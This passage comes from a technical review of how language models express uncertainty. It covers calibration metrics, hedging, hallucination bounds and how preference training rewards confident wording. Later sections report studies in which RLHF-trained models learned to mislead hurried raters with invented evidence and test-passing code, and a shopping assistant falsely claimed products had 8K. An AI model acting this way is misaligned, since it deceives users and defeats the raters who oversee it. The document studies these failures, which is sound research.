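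Duan and colleagues then tested whether models' hedges, read in this way, separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was clearly above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but fell below 0.5 for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. They also fitted a new value for each hedge to best predict whether a model's answers were correct. Software that has to decide which answers to trust can use the fitted table, but the table isn't evidence that the wording is calibrated for readers, who will still interpret "likely" in their own way.

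Terranova and colleagues found that readers also differ from one another, which a table of averages conceals. People's interpretations depend on the context, their expertise and what they already believe about the claim. They disagree most about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models with a benchmark that pools 20 human studies. In those studies, some people put "possible" near 0% and others near 50%, probably because some take it to mean "not ruled out" and others "could go either way". Hardly anyone's interpretation is therefore close to the human average of about 37%. The models averaged about 51%.

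The probabilities assigned to opposite terms do not necessarily add up to 100%. The average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% for humans and about 96% for models. An evaluator who converts "unlikely to be wrong" into "likely to be right" therefore changes the implied probability.

The alternative to a table is a *judging model*, a second language model that reads the whole sentence and scores how confident it sounds. It can score phrases that no table lists. The judge may, however, score the claim's truth instead of its wording. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when they judged the accompanying statement to be true, and the effect was much larger in models than in people. If a judge does this, right answers will get higher confidence scores than their wording justifies, and the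 AUROC will be too high. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) therefore prompts the judge to use only the tone of the sentence and to ignore outside knowledge.

Researchers check such judges against people. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) added hedges such as "highly likely" to 100 answers and found that the judge's scores generally matched the range of human interpretations. The comparison has to use ratings from many people because they interpret the same word differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore rejects the common shortcut of having the researchers check the scores themselves.

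Neither method handles abstentions well, because "I don't know" contains no claim that could be right or wrong. One of the judging prompts in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* assigns an empty claim and a confidence of 1.0 to an answer that avoids the question, so an average that included these scores would count an admission of ignorance as complete certainty. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess at 25%. Leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that decline the hardest questions.

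### Scoring long answers claim by claim

The sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and is probably about 190 kilometres long" contains two claims. Only the second is hedged, and either could be wrong while the other is right. A single confidence score for the whole sentence would hide this difference in confidence.

Evaluators therefore use a language model to split the answer into separate claims, and a judge scores the confidence of each one, as in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). To measure calibration, they also need to establish whether each claim is true. They can then apply the usual formulas as if each claim were a short answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, in which the model attaches a confidence number to every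 sentence and a judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct. With this method, however, a sentence like the one about the canal would get one number for two claims.

When claims are pooled across answers, an answer with twenty claims counts twenty times as much as an answer with one, so a model can lower its apparent calibration error by padding an answer with facts it is sure to get right. Claims in the same answer also tend to be wrong together. If a biography describes the wrong person, most of its details will be wrong, so a hundred claims from five biographies provide much less evidence than answers to a hundred separate questions.

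### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on how the evaluator groups answers into bins. Suppose four of Model A's five answers at 0.5 had been right instead of two. The model would then be underconfident by 0.3 on those five answers and overconfident by 0.3 on the other half. Its ECE would be 0.30 if the two halves were in separate bins, but 0 if they shared one wide bin, because the errors would cancel.

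Language models make this worse because they use so few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Because the values cluster, most equal-width bins are nearly empty. The usual alternative is *equal-mass* bins, which each hold about the same number of answers. Switching to them lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on a general-knowledge test from 0.082 to 0.051, although its answers and stated confidences were unchanged.

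Switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins can also raise ECE. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that the switch raised the ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. Sonnet 5 had half the error of Jev, a specialised decision model whose confidences spread more evenly, when the bins were equal-width, but about the same error when they were equal-mass. A difference of a few hundredths in ECE between two papers may therefore be due only to their binning.

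Small samples also bias ECE upward. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so random gaps do not cancel. If a version of Model B were perfectly calibrated and each of its answers had a 50% chance of being right, it would get exactly five right in a set of ten questions only about a quarter of the time. Its ECE would be above zero on every other set and would average 0.12 across all sets.

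Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed the same bias in a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 examples and 15 bins, the measured ECE was consistently substantial, even though the true error was zero. The bias is largest for the best-calibrated models, so it makes good and mediocre models look more alike. Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of examples, and as many of them as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Larger samples also help. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated subsets from 771 test items. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and the spread between subsets fell to a fifth of what it was with 50.

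### Grading errors and question difficulty

All of these measures require knowing which answers are right. Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text usually needs an automatic grader, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a model is right on exactly 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, and the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. Measured accuracy drops to 81%, and the calibrated model looks overconfident. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to account for grading errors when reporting accuracy. Evaluators have people label a sample of answers, estimate how often the judging model errs in each direction, and widen the margin of error to match.

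Grading errors distort the evaluation of a confidence measure more when the errors and the measure depend on the same property of the answer, such as its length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined seven ways of grading answers. Some count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which makes the grade depend on length. Many confidence measures also depend on length, because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added token. The measure then gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) recounts that even a simple token count can look like a competitive confidence measure under word-overlap grading, but comes last under a grader unaffected by length. Santilli and colleagues found that language models used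 as judges were the least biased by length. Exact matching avoids the problem unless long replies are harder to parse and the grader marks unparsed replies as wrong.

Measured calibration can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the model. A model that is always very confident will seem well calibrated on easy questions, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions. GPT-4o, an older model, was right 91.3% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, with an ECE of 3.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 21.4% of the time, with an ECE of 70.5%. A program that stated 92% confidence on every question would have done about as well, with ECEs of 0.7% and 70.6%. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o varied its confidence from question to question.

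Question difficulty also affects the other measures. AUROC requires both right and wrong answers, so it is undefined when a model gets everything right and unstable when the model makes only a few errors. The Brier score contains the term acc(1 − acc), which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are, so a model can get a better Brier score on easier questions without being any better at judging its own answers. Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models answer the same questions and the set includes both easy and hard ones.

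### Judging confidence by the decisions it supports

People use a model's confidence to decide whether to act on its answers, so which model serves them better can depend on the stakes. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one point and acting on a wrong one loses four. Acting is then worthwhile on average only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. A user who trusts Model A acts on its five answers at 0.9, three of which are right, and loses five points overall. A user of Model B never acts and ends with zero, which is the better result. If acting on a wrong answer loses only 1.25 points, the break-even probability falls to 56%. Model A's user then gains half a point overall and does better than Model B's user, who still never acts.

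Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turned this idea into a measure called *calibration decision loss*. It is the most that any user could gain, in any decision whose payoffs stay within fixed limits, by learning how often the model is right at each stated confidence. The cautious user of Model A, for example, would save five points by learning that answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 60% of the time. ECE is an upper bound on such losses, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the bound is loose.

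ECE can also jump after a trivial change. If Model B had stated 0.501 on its five right answers and 0.499 on its five wrong ones, its ECE would have risen from 0 to about 0.50. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) therefore argues that a calibration measure should limit the harm to anyone who relies on the predictions, and that researchers should be able to estimate it accurately from a small sample. The paper introduces the first measure that meets both requirements.

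Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average over users instead of looking for the worst case. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines users with every possible threshold t between 0 and 1. A user acts on an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and not acting earns 0. With this cost, acting pays exactly when the true probability of being right exceeds t. Averaging over all thresholds gives each answer the score

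- s, if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong

The expected score is s + (1 − p) · ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p, so this rule is proper too. But it is asymmetric, because a right answer can never score more than 1, while a wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. On average, Model A scores 0.03, Model B 0.15 and the recalibrated Model A 0.16.

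Wu and colleagues tested twelve models and found cases where the older measures missed a large difference. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same accuracy (about 20%) and ECE (68.1% and 68.8%), and they ranked their answers about equally well, but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers with a confidence close to 1, so a user with almost any threshold would have acted on them. In practice, however, BAS closely followed the logarithmic score, which penalizes the same mistakes. The main advantage of BAS is that it can be interpreted in terms of decisions, though this interpretation assumes that all thresholds are equally common. The formula can also give more weight to high thresholds, as a hospital would want.

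The way researchers asked for confidence also changed the result. When they had Llama 3.3 list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most probable, its BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25 while its accuracy hardly changed. Wu and colleagues then tried recalibration, which adjusts each stated confidence to match how often answers given with that confidence were right on a separate set of questions. This cut Llama's ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% but raised its BAS only to 0.02. The corrected confidences no longer misled users, but they seldom justified acting on an answer, because the model still answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly and its confidence did not reliably distinguish those answers from the wrong ones.

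## What next-word prediction teaches about uncertainty

Researchers call next-word prediction, the first stage of training, *pretraining*. At each step, the training program computes a loss from q, the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used:

loss = −ln q

This is the logarithmic score, extended from two outcomes to as many as there are tokens, and it is still a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in passages the model cannot tell apart, the words "The Suez Canal opened in" lead to 1869 seven times in ten and to 1859 three times. If the model gives 1869 the probability q and 1859 the rest, its expected loss is

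−0.7 · ln q − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

If one token follows a context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities q and 1 − q has an expected log loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, and its minimum is at q = 0.7. Pretraining therefore favors calibrated token probabilities, although its purpose is only to predict text.

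Next-word predictions are scored against what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. If three in ten writers give the same wrong year for an event, the best prediction assigns that year a probability of 30%. A model that predicts text with calibrated probabilities is therefore calibrated about facts only where the text is mostly right.

### How well calibrated base models are

Early tests gave conflicting results. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were poorly calibrated when they answered questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found good calibration in the largest models it tested on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, especially when the prompt included a few solved examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base model's probabilities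 for the answer letters A to D were well calibrated, and that reinforcement learning made their calibration worse.

Multiple-choice answers are convenient to study because the letter is a single token. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's intrinsic confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, obscure facts and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every case, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest.

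If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from it on all those questions would lower the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. They then assume that training finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. This assumption is most plausible when the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

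Step-by-step reasoning removes that advantage, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On mathematics problems, the same base models were calibrated when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, their most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers were different.

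Calibration also weakens in long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models continue encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' average uncertainty about their own text with their average loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model, but the uncertainty rose steadily as the texts grew longer. In pretraining a model continues only human text, so it never learns to recover from its own small mistakes. Larger models were moderately better calibrated on programs but hardly any better on prose.

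### Why the words are less calibrated than the probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in six base models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The probabilities of the four option letters had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10. *DiCal* (2026) also reports good calibration for one of these models on the same test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented each option in turn and asked the models how likely it was to be correct. The ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52 when the models answered with percentages, and between 0.27 and 0.41 when they answered with labels from "very low" to "very high".

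Exactly one option in four was right, so a program that always stated 25% would have had a Brier score of 0.19. Five of the six models scored worse than this when they stated percentages, but five scored better when the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters. The models had usable information about each option. When the researchers asked whether an option was correct and measured the probability of the token "true", the ECE was between 0.02 and 0.19.

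One reason to expect this gap is that the pretraining loss never compares a hedge with the model's own chance of being right. It treats "I think" as more tokens to predict, and the best probability for them is the share of writers who would hedge at that point in that kind of text. Those writers hedged because of what they knew. An encyclopedia states the Suez Canal's opening year flatly, while someone on a forum may write "I think it was 1869", so a model learns that hedges are more common on forums.

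The mismatch should be greatest for obscure facts. Most people who write down a private person's date of birth know it, perhaps because they are relatives or are writing an obituary, so they don't hedge. A model trained on their sentences learns to state such dates without hedging, even when its probability is spread over hundreds of dates.

Human hedges still carry some information. Hedges are common on topics that many writers were unsure about, such as disputed dates, and a model will learn to use them there. This may partly explain why hedging was a weak sign of error in Sadi and colleagues' study.

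Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention that models may state overconfident percentages because they imitate human habits, but their experiment does not test this. Base models may also state poor percentages because nobody has trained them to follow requests for a confidence estimate.

### From calibrated prediction to false statements

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a *hallucination*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that calibrated prediction leads to such errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof links writing to the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. They also argue that models keep guessing after later training because of how tests are usually scored.

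1. **The texts.** Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the source from which developers sampled the training text, and q(x) its probability in the model's output. The source contains no errors. The *generative error rate* is the total probability that q gives to errors.
2. **The is-it-valid problem.** Build a test in which half the texts come from the source p and half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. The task is to label each text as valid or as an error.
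3. **The threshold.** Use the model as a classifier by labelling x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. This is the probability that each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and chose among them evenly.
4. **The bound.** For any model,

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p and q give to the texts above the threshold. It measures miscalibration only at this threshold.

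The proof covers the two mistakes the classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, while the error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). The model therefore produces accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

For the case where the classifier rejects valid texts, let r be their share of the source. Their share of the test is r/2, because only half the test comes from the source. The model must give the texts at or below the threshold a total probability of at least r − δ. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

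If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, and right about every false one, so its error rate is ½. With δ = 0, the bound on the model's error rate is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

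### Birthdays that appear once

A large body of text gives some people's birthdays many times, some once and most never. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a birthday it has not seen by counting the items that occur exactly once in a sample, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one item at random, it will be absent from what remains only if it occurred once. The share of the sample made up of such items therefore estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new.

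Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays the training text never mentions. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the true date from the other 364. Any classifier is wrong about half the time on these people, and doubling that gives an error rate of nearly 100%. Over all birthdays, the error rate is about 20%.

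The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

generative error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 is the number of valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0% with 100 million statements and 7.7% with a million. "At least about 20%" is therefore an approximation that holds only for very large amounts of text.

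The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to the bound. It memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as writers do and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million statements, it would err at most 20.1% of the time. All its errors concern people it never saw, not people it saw once.

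### Assumptions and objections

The bound assumes, unrealistically, that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. That is reasonable when the training text contains errors, but not necessarily when users ask about facts in different proportions. People who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors than the bound suggests.

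The birthday result also assumes that facts are independent and follow no pattern. This assumption fits birthdays better than nationalities, which a model can often guess from a name. Rarity also doesn't explain every error. Models are known for inventing references, even though book and article titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models representing the facts poorly, which also raises the misclassification rate. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

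The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when all the texts above the threshold become slightly more or less probable together. If δ were not zero, a simple rescaling of these probabilities would lower the loss, so δ should be small in a well-trained base model. But Cao and colleagues note that developers often block low-probability tokens when they generate text. This changes q and can increase δ.

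Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. A calibrated model would have made about twice as many false statements, but these models also became more miscalibrated, so the result is consistent with the bound. The share of facts seen once is therefore not, by itself, a reliable minimum for a real model's error rate.

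The theorem also does not account for hedges. It classifies every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so a wrong date after "I think" counts the same as a wrong date stated flatly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

### Why avoiding these errors means departing from calibrated prediction

If a model makes no errors, the bound requires δ to be at least twice the misclassification rate, minus |V|/|E|. This minimum is large for facts that nobody could infer from the training text.

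Suppose that 90% of the texts about one person's birthday give the date and 10% say that the writer doesn't know it. A model that has learned these proportions but not the date minimises its loss by writing "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreading the other 90% evenly over all 365 dates. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ, here the gap between how often the model and the texts say this, is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and its loss is infinite whenever a text gives the date. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would only change how often the model learns to say it. The model would learn to abstain where writers do, which may not be where it lacks the answer.

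Calibration in this theorem means matching the text that people write, not agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" about every birthday it has not seen is a poor predictor of text, but its replies don't mislead anyone. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well later training can teach a model to express its confidence. Kalai and colleagues write that these errors are inevitable only for base models.

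To miscalibrate a small T5 model on purpose, Miao and Kearns trained it on invented biographies and, late in training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. False statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. A model must be miscalibrated in this way to avoid errors about unlearnable facts, but miscalibration doesn't always reduce errors.

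### Which conditions of human feedback pretraining meets

Next-word prediction meets three of the five conditions for learning calibrated speech, as far as token probabilities are concerned. The loss uses the exact probability the model assigned, penalises a confident wrong prediction more than an unsure one, and adjusts the model's parameters directly. Another condition, that someone finds out whether the claim was true, is met only as far as the training text is accurate. The remaining condition, that admitting ignorance is penalised less than an error, is not met, because "I don't know" is a good prediction only where writers tend to say it.

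Only the last condition holds for words that express doubt, and the feedback measures how well the model predicted someone else's wording. The model gives no answers of its own during pretraining, so it can't be penalized for answering confidently and being wrong.

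## How training on human preferences rewards sounding sure

Unlike pretraining, preference training scores answers that the model wrote itself. The scores usually come from a reward model fitted to the choices of raters, who may be people or other models. If raters tend to pick the answer that sounds surer, the language model learns to sound sure.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

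P(A chosen over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores. For each recorded choice, the training program computes

loss = −ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

The reward model's loss is again the logarithmic score, applied to the rater's choice, so it is lowest when the model correctly predicts how often raters pick each answer.

Suppose raters compare "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" with "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869", and 60% pick the first. The best score difference makes σ equal to 0.6:

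R(plain) − R(hedged) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Raters who don't know the date will have the same preference between the hedged and plain versions of "1859", so the plain version gains 0.41 there too. Dropping the hedge raises the reward by the same amount whether the answer has a 95% or a 5% chance of being right.

Training can also turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, weighted by a number β, when the model drifts from its starting point. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of the plain wording are its starting odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β). If the model starts at even odds and β is 1, it will drop the hedge 60% of the time, which matches how often raters prefer the plain wording. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, and the model will drop the hedge 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short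 of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

### Bias in preference data and reward models

Real preference data contain a small bias against hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of comparisons and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters thus slightly favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. But the paired texts also differed in content, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because more of them were wrong.

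Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on these collections and found it much more biased than the raters. Its average score for replies about capital cities was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the data, raters chose hedged texts only about 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have exaggerated the raters' bias, although short replies about capitals may be unlike most of the text it learned from.

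Reward models can also give answers higher scores for stating a high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in their stated confidence, which was a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer.

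Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and four near the top of a public leaderboard. They gave each model the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such scores can therefore get a higher reward for a wrong answer without a hedge than for the right answer with one.

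### How a rater differs from a listener

Every judgment a rater makes in preference training changes the model's parameters, so the model gets feedback more reliably than a speaker does in ordinary conversation. But the rater often doesn't find out whether the claim was true. In the witness experiments, people preferred the confident speaker until they learned of his mistake. A rater who can't check an answer never learns of the mistake, and so keeps preferring the confident answer.

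In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when raters have too little time to check answers. Participants had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers compared small models before and after reinforcement learning on rewards that imitated human judgement. With a reward model built from the votes of ordinary chatbot users, approval of the answers about passages rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On questions that both versions got wrong, participants accepted 46.7% of the answers before reinforcement learning and 70.2% after it.

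The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and they wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. The experiment therefore concerns persuasion in general, not just the dropping of hedges, but it shows that a reward based on hurried judgements can make errors harder to notice.

Raters also rarely experience the consequences of an answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer could not. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. In one version of the training, another language model rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the rating model first saw a simulation of what happened after the customer's decision.

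When assistants were trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose but the real value to customers fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. One of these assistants falsely told a customer that two of the products offered 8K. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the assistant said that no product met the requirement. Training used simulated raters, but Liang and colleagues also tested the assistants with people, who were more satisfied and made better purchases with the one trained on delayed ratings.

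### What preference training does to calibration

Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than expressions of certainty without preference training, and that preference-trained models did the reverse. This fits the bias in the reward models but doesn't prove that the bias caused it, since the developers may have changed other things between versions.

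Leng and colleagues compared models' stated confidence before and after preference training. On a test of everyday knowledge, the models' confidence scores, from 0 to 10, were spread out before training and bunched near the top afterwards. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training worsened calibration, but their results for Llama 3 8B are more mixed. They tested that model on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and its expected calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons.

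Expected calibration error (ECE) often fell because the answers improved. On school mathematics problems with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, which barely changed, from about 99% before training to nearly 100% after.

A further comparison gives clearer evidence that the reward affects stated confidence. Leng and colleagues repeated the training with the same uncorrected reward model, using prompts that asked for a confidence score. When the resulting Llama model answered mathematics problems directly, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

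Leng and colleagues' result is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was often better calibrated than sampled probability. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence after preference training, while Leng and colleagues compared the same measure before and after. Stated confidence can get worse with training and still be better calibrated than sampled probability if sampled probability gets worse by more.

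Preference training rewards a model for favoring the answers that raters prefer, which makes its samples agree more often than its knowledge justifies. Suppose a base model gives the answer 1869 a probability of 70% and 1859 a probability of 30%, and 60% of raters prefer 1869. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model, is 0.1, the best policy gives 1869 a probability of over 99%. Tian and colleagues found that preference training generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities.

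Stated confidence was not always better than sampled probability. On science questions, Claude 1's ECE was 0.265 for stated confidence and 0.216 for sampled probability. On trivia, stated confidence cut the ECE of Llama 2 70B's chat version from 0.151 to 0.071, but gave a worse Brier score even after rescaling (0.186 against 0.156). The prompt also mattered. On the science questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.065 when it listed four guesses, but 0.234 when it gave one guess with a probability, which was only slightly better than the 0.256 for sampled probability. These results show that a preference-trained model can state useful confidences, but they don't show that preference training taught it to do so.

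### How users respond to confident answers

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions with varied instructions. The models were wrong in 47% of the answers that expressed certainty and 68% of those that hedged, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy. But the models rarely expressed certainty or hedged unless the prompt encouraged it.

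Users can mistake plain answers for confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on about 90% of replies that expressed certainty, about 90% of plain replies, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and about 10% of hedged ones. Rewarding a model for dropping hedges therefore leads users to trust its answers about as much as if they expressed certainty.

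When participants learned whether each answer was right, they began to act more like the listeners in the witness experiments. In one 50-round game, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was well calibrated afterwards. Participants made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% in a version where the AI had instead hedged on five right answers. Confident errors did more lasting damage than needless hedges, but a rater who judges a single pair of answers has no chance to record that damage.

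Newer models make fewer confident errors, at least when they are more accurate overall. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models from 2024 in five languages. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for the 8B version. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or unsure. Bilingual participants, who again saw only the opening words of each reply, relied on about 65% of the strongly worded ones.

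Adding hedges doesn't always help, because readers may discount them. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. They relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese too (79%, against 66% in English). If people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, about 12% of GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers would be wrong and relied on, compared with 7% in English.

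In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that a model's full explanation does little to help people judge whether its answer is right. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while a token-based measure of the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People's estimates were better when the researchers analysed only cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

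### Correcting the reward

Developers can try to remove the bias before it reaches the language model. Leng and colleagues tested two ways to do this with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

1. Take a pair of answers, one that raters chose and one that they rejected.
2. Make two copies of each, one with a random high confidence and one with a random low confidence.
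3. Train the reward model to give the chosen answer a better score with high confidence, and the rejected answer a better score with low confidence.
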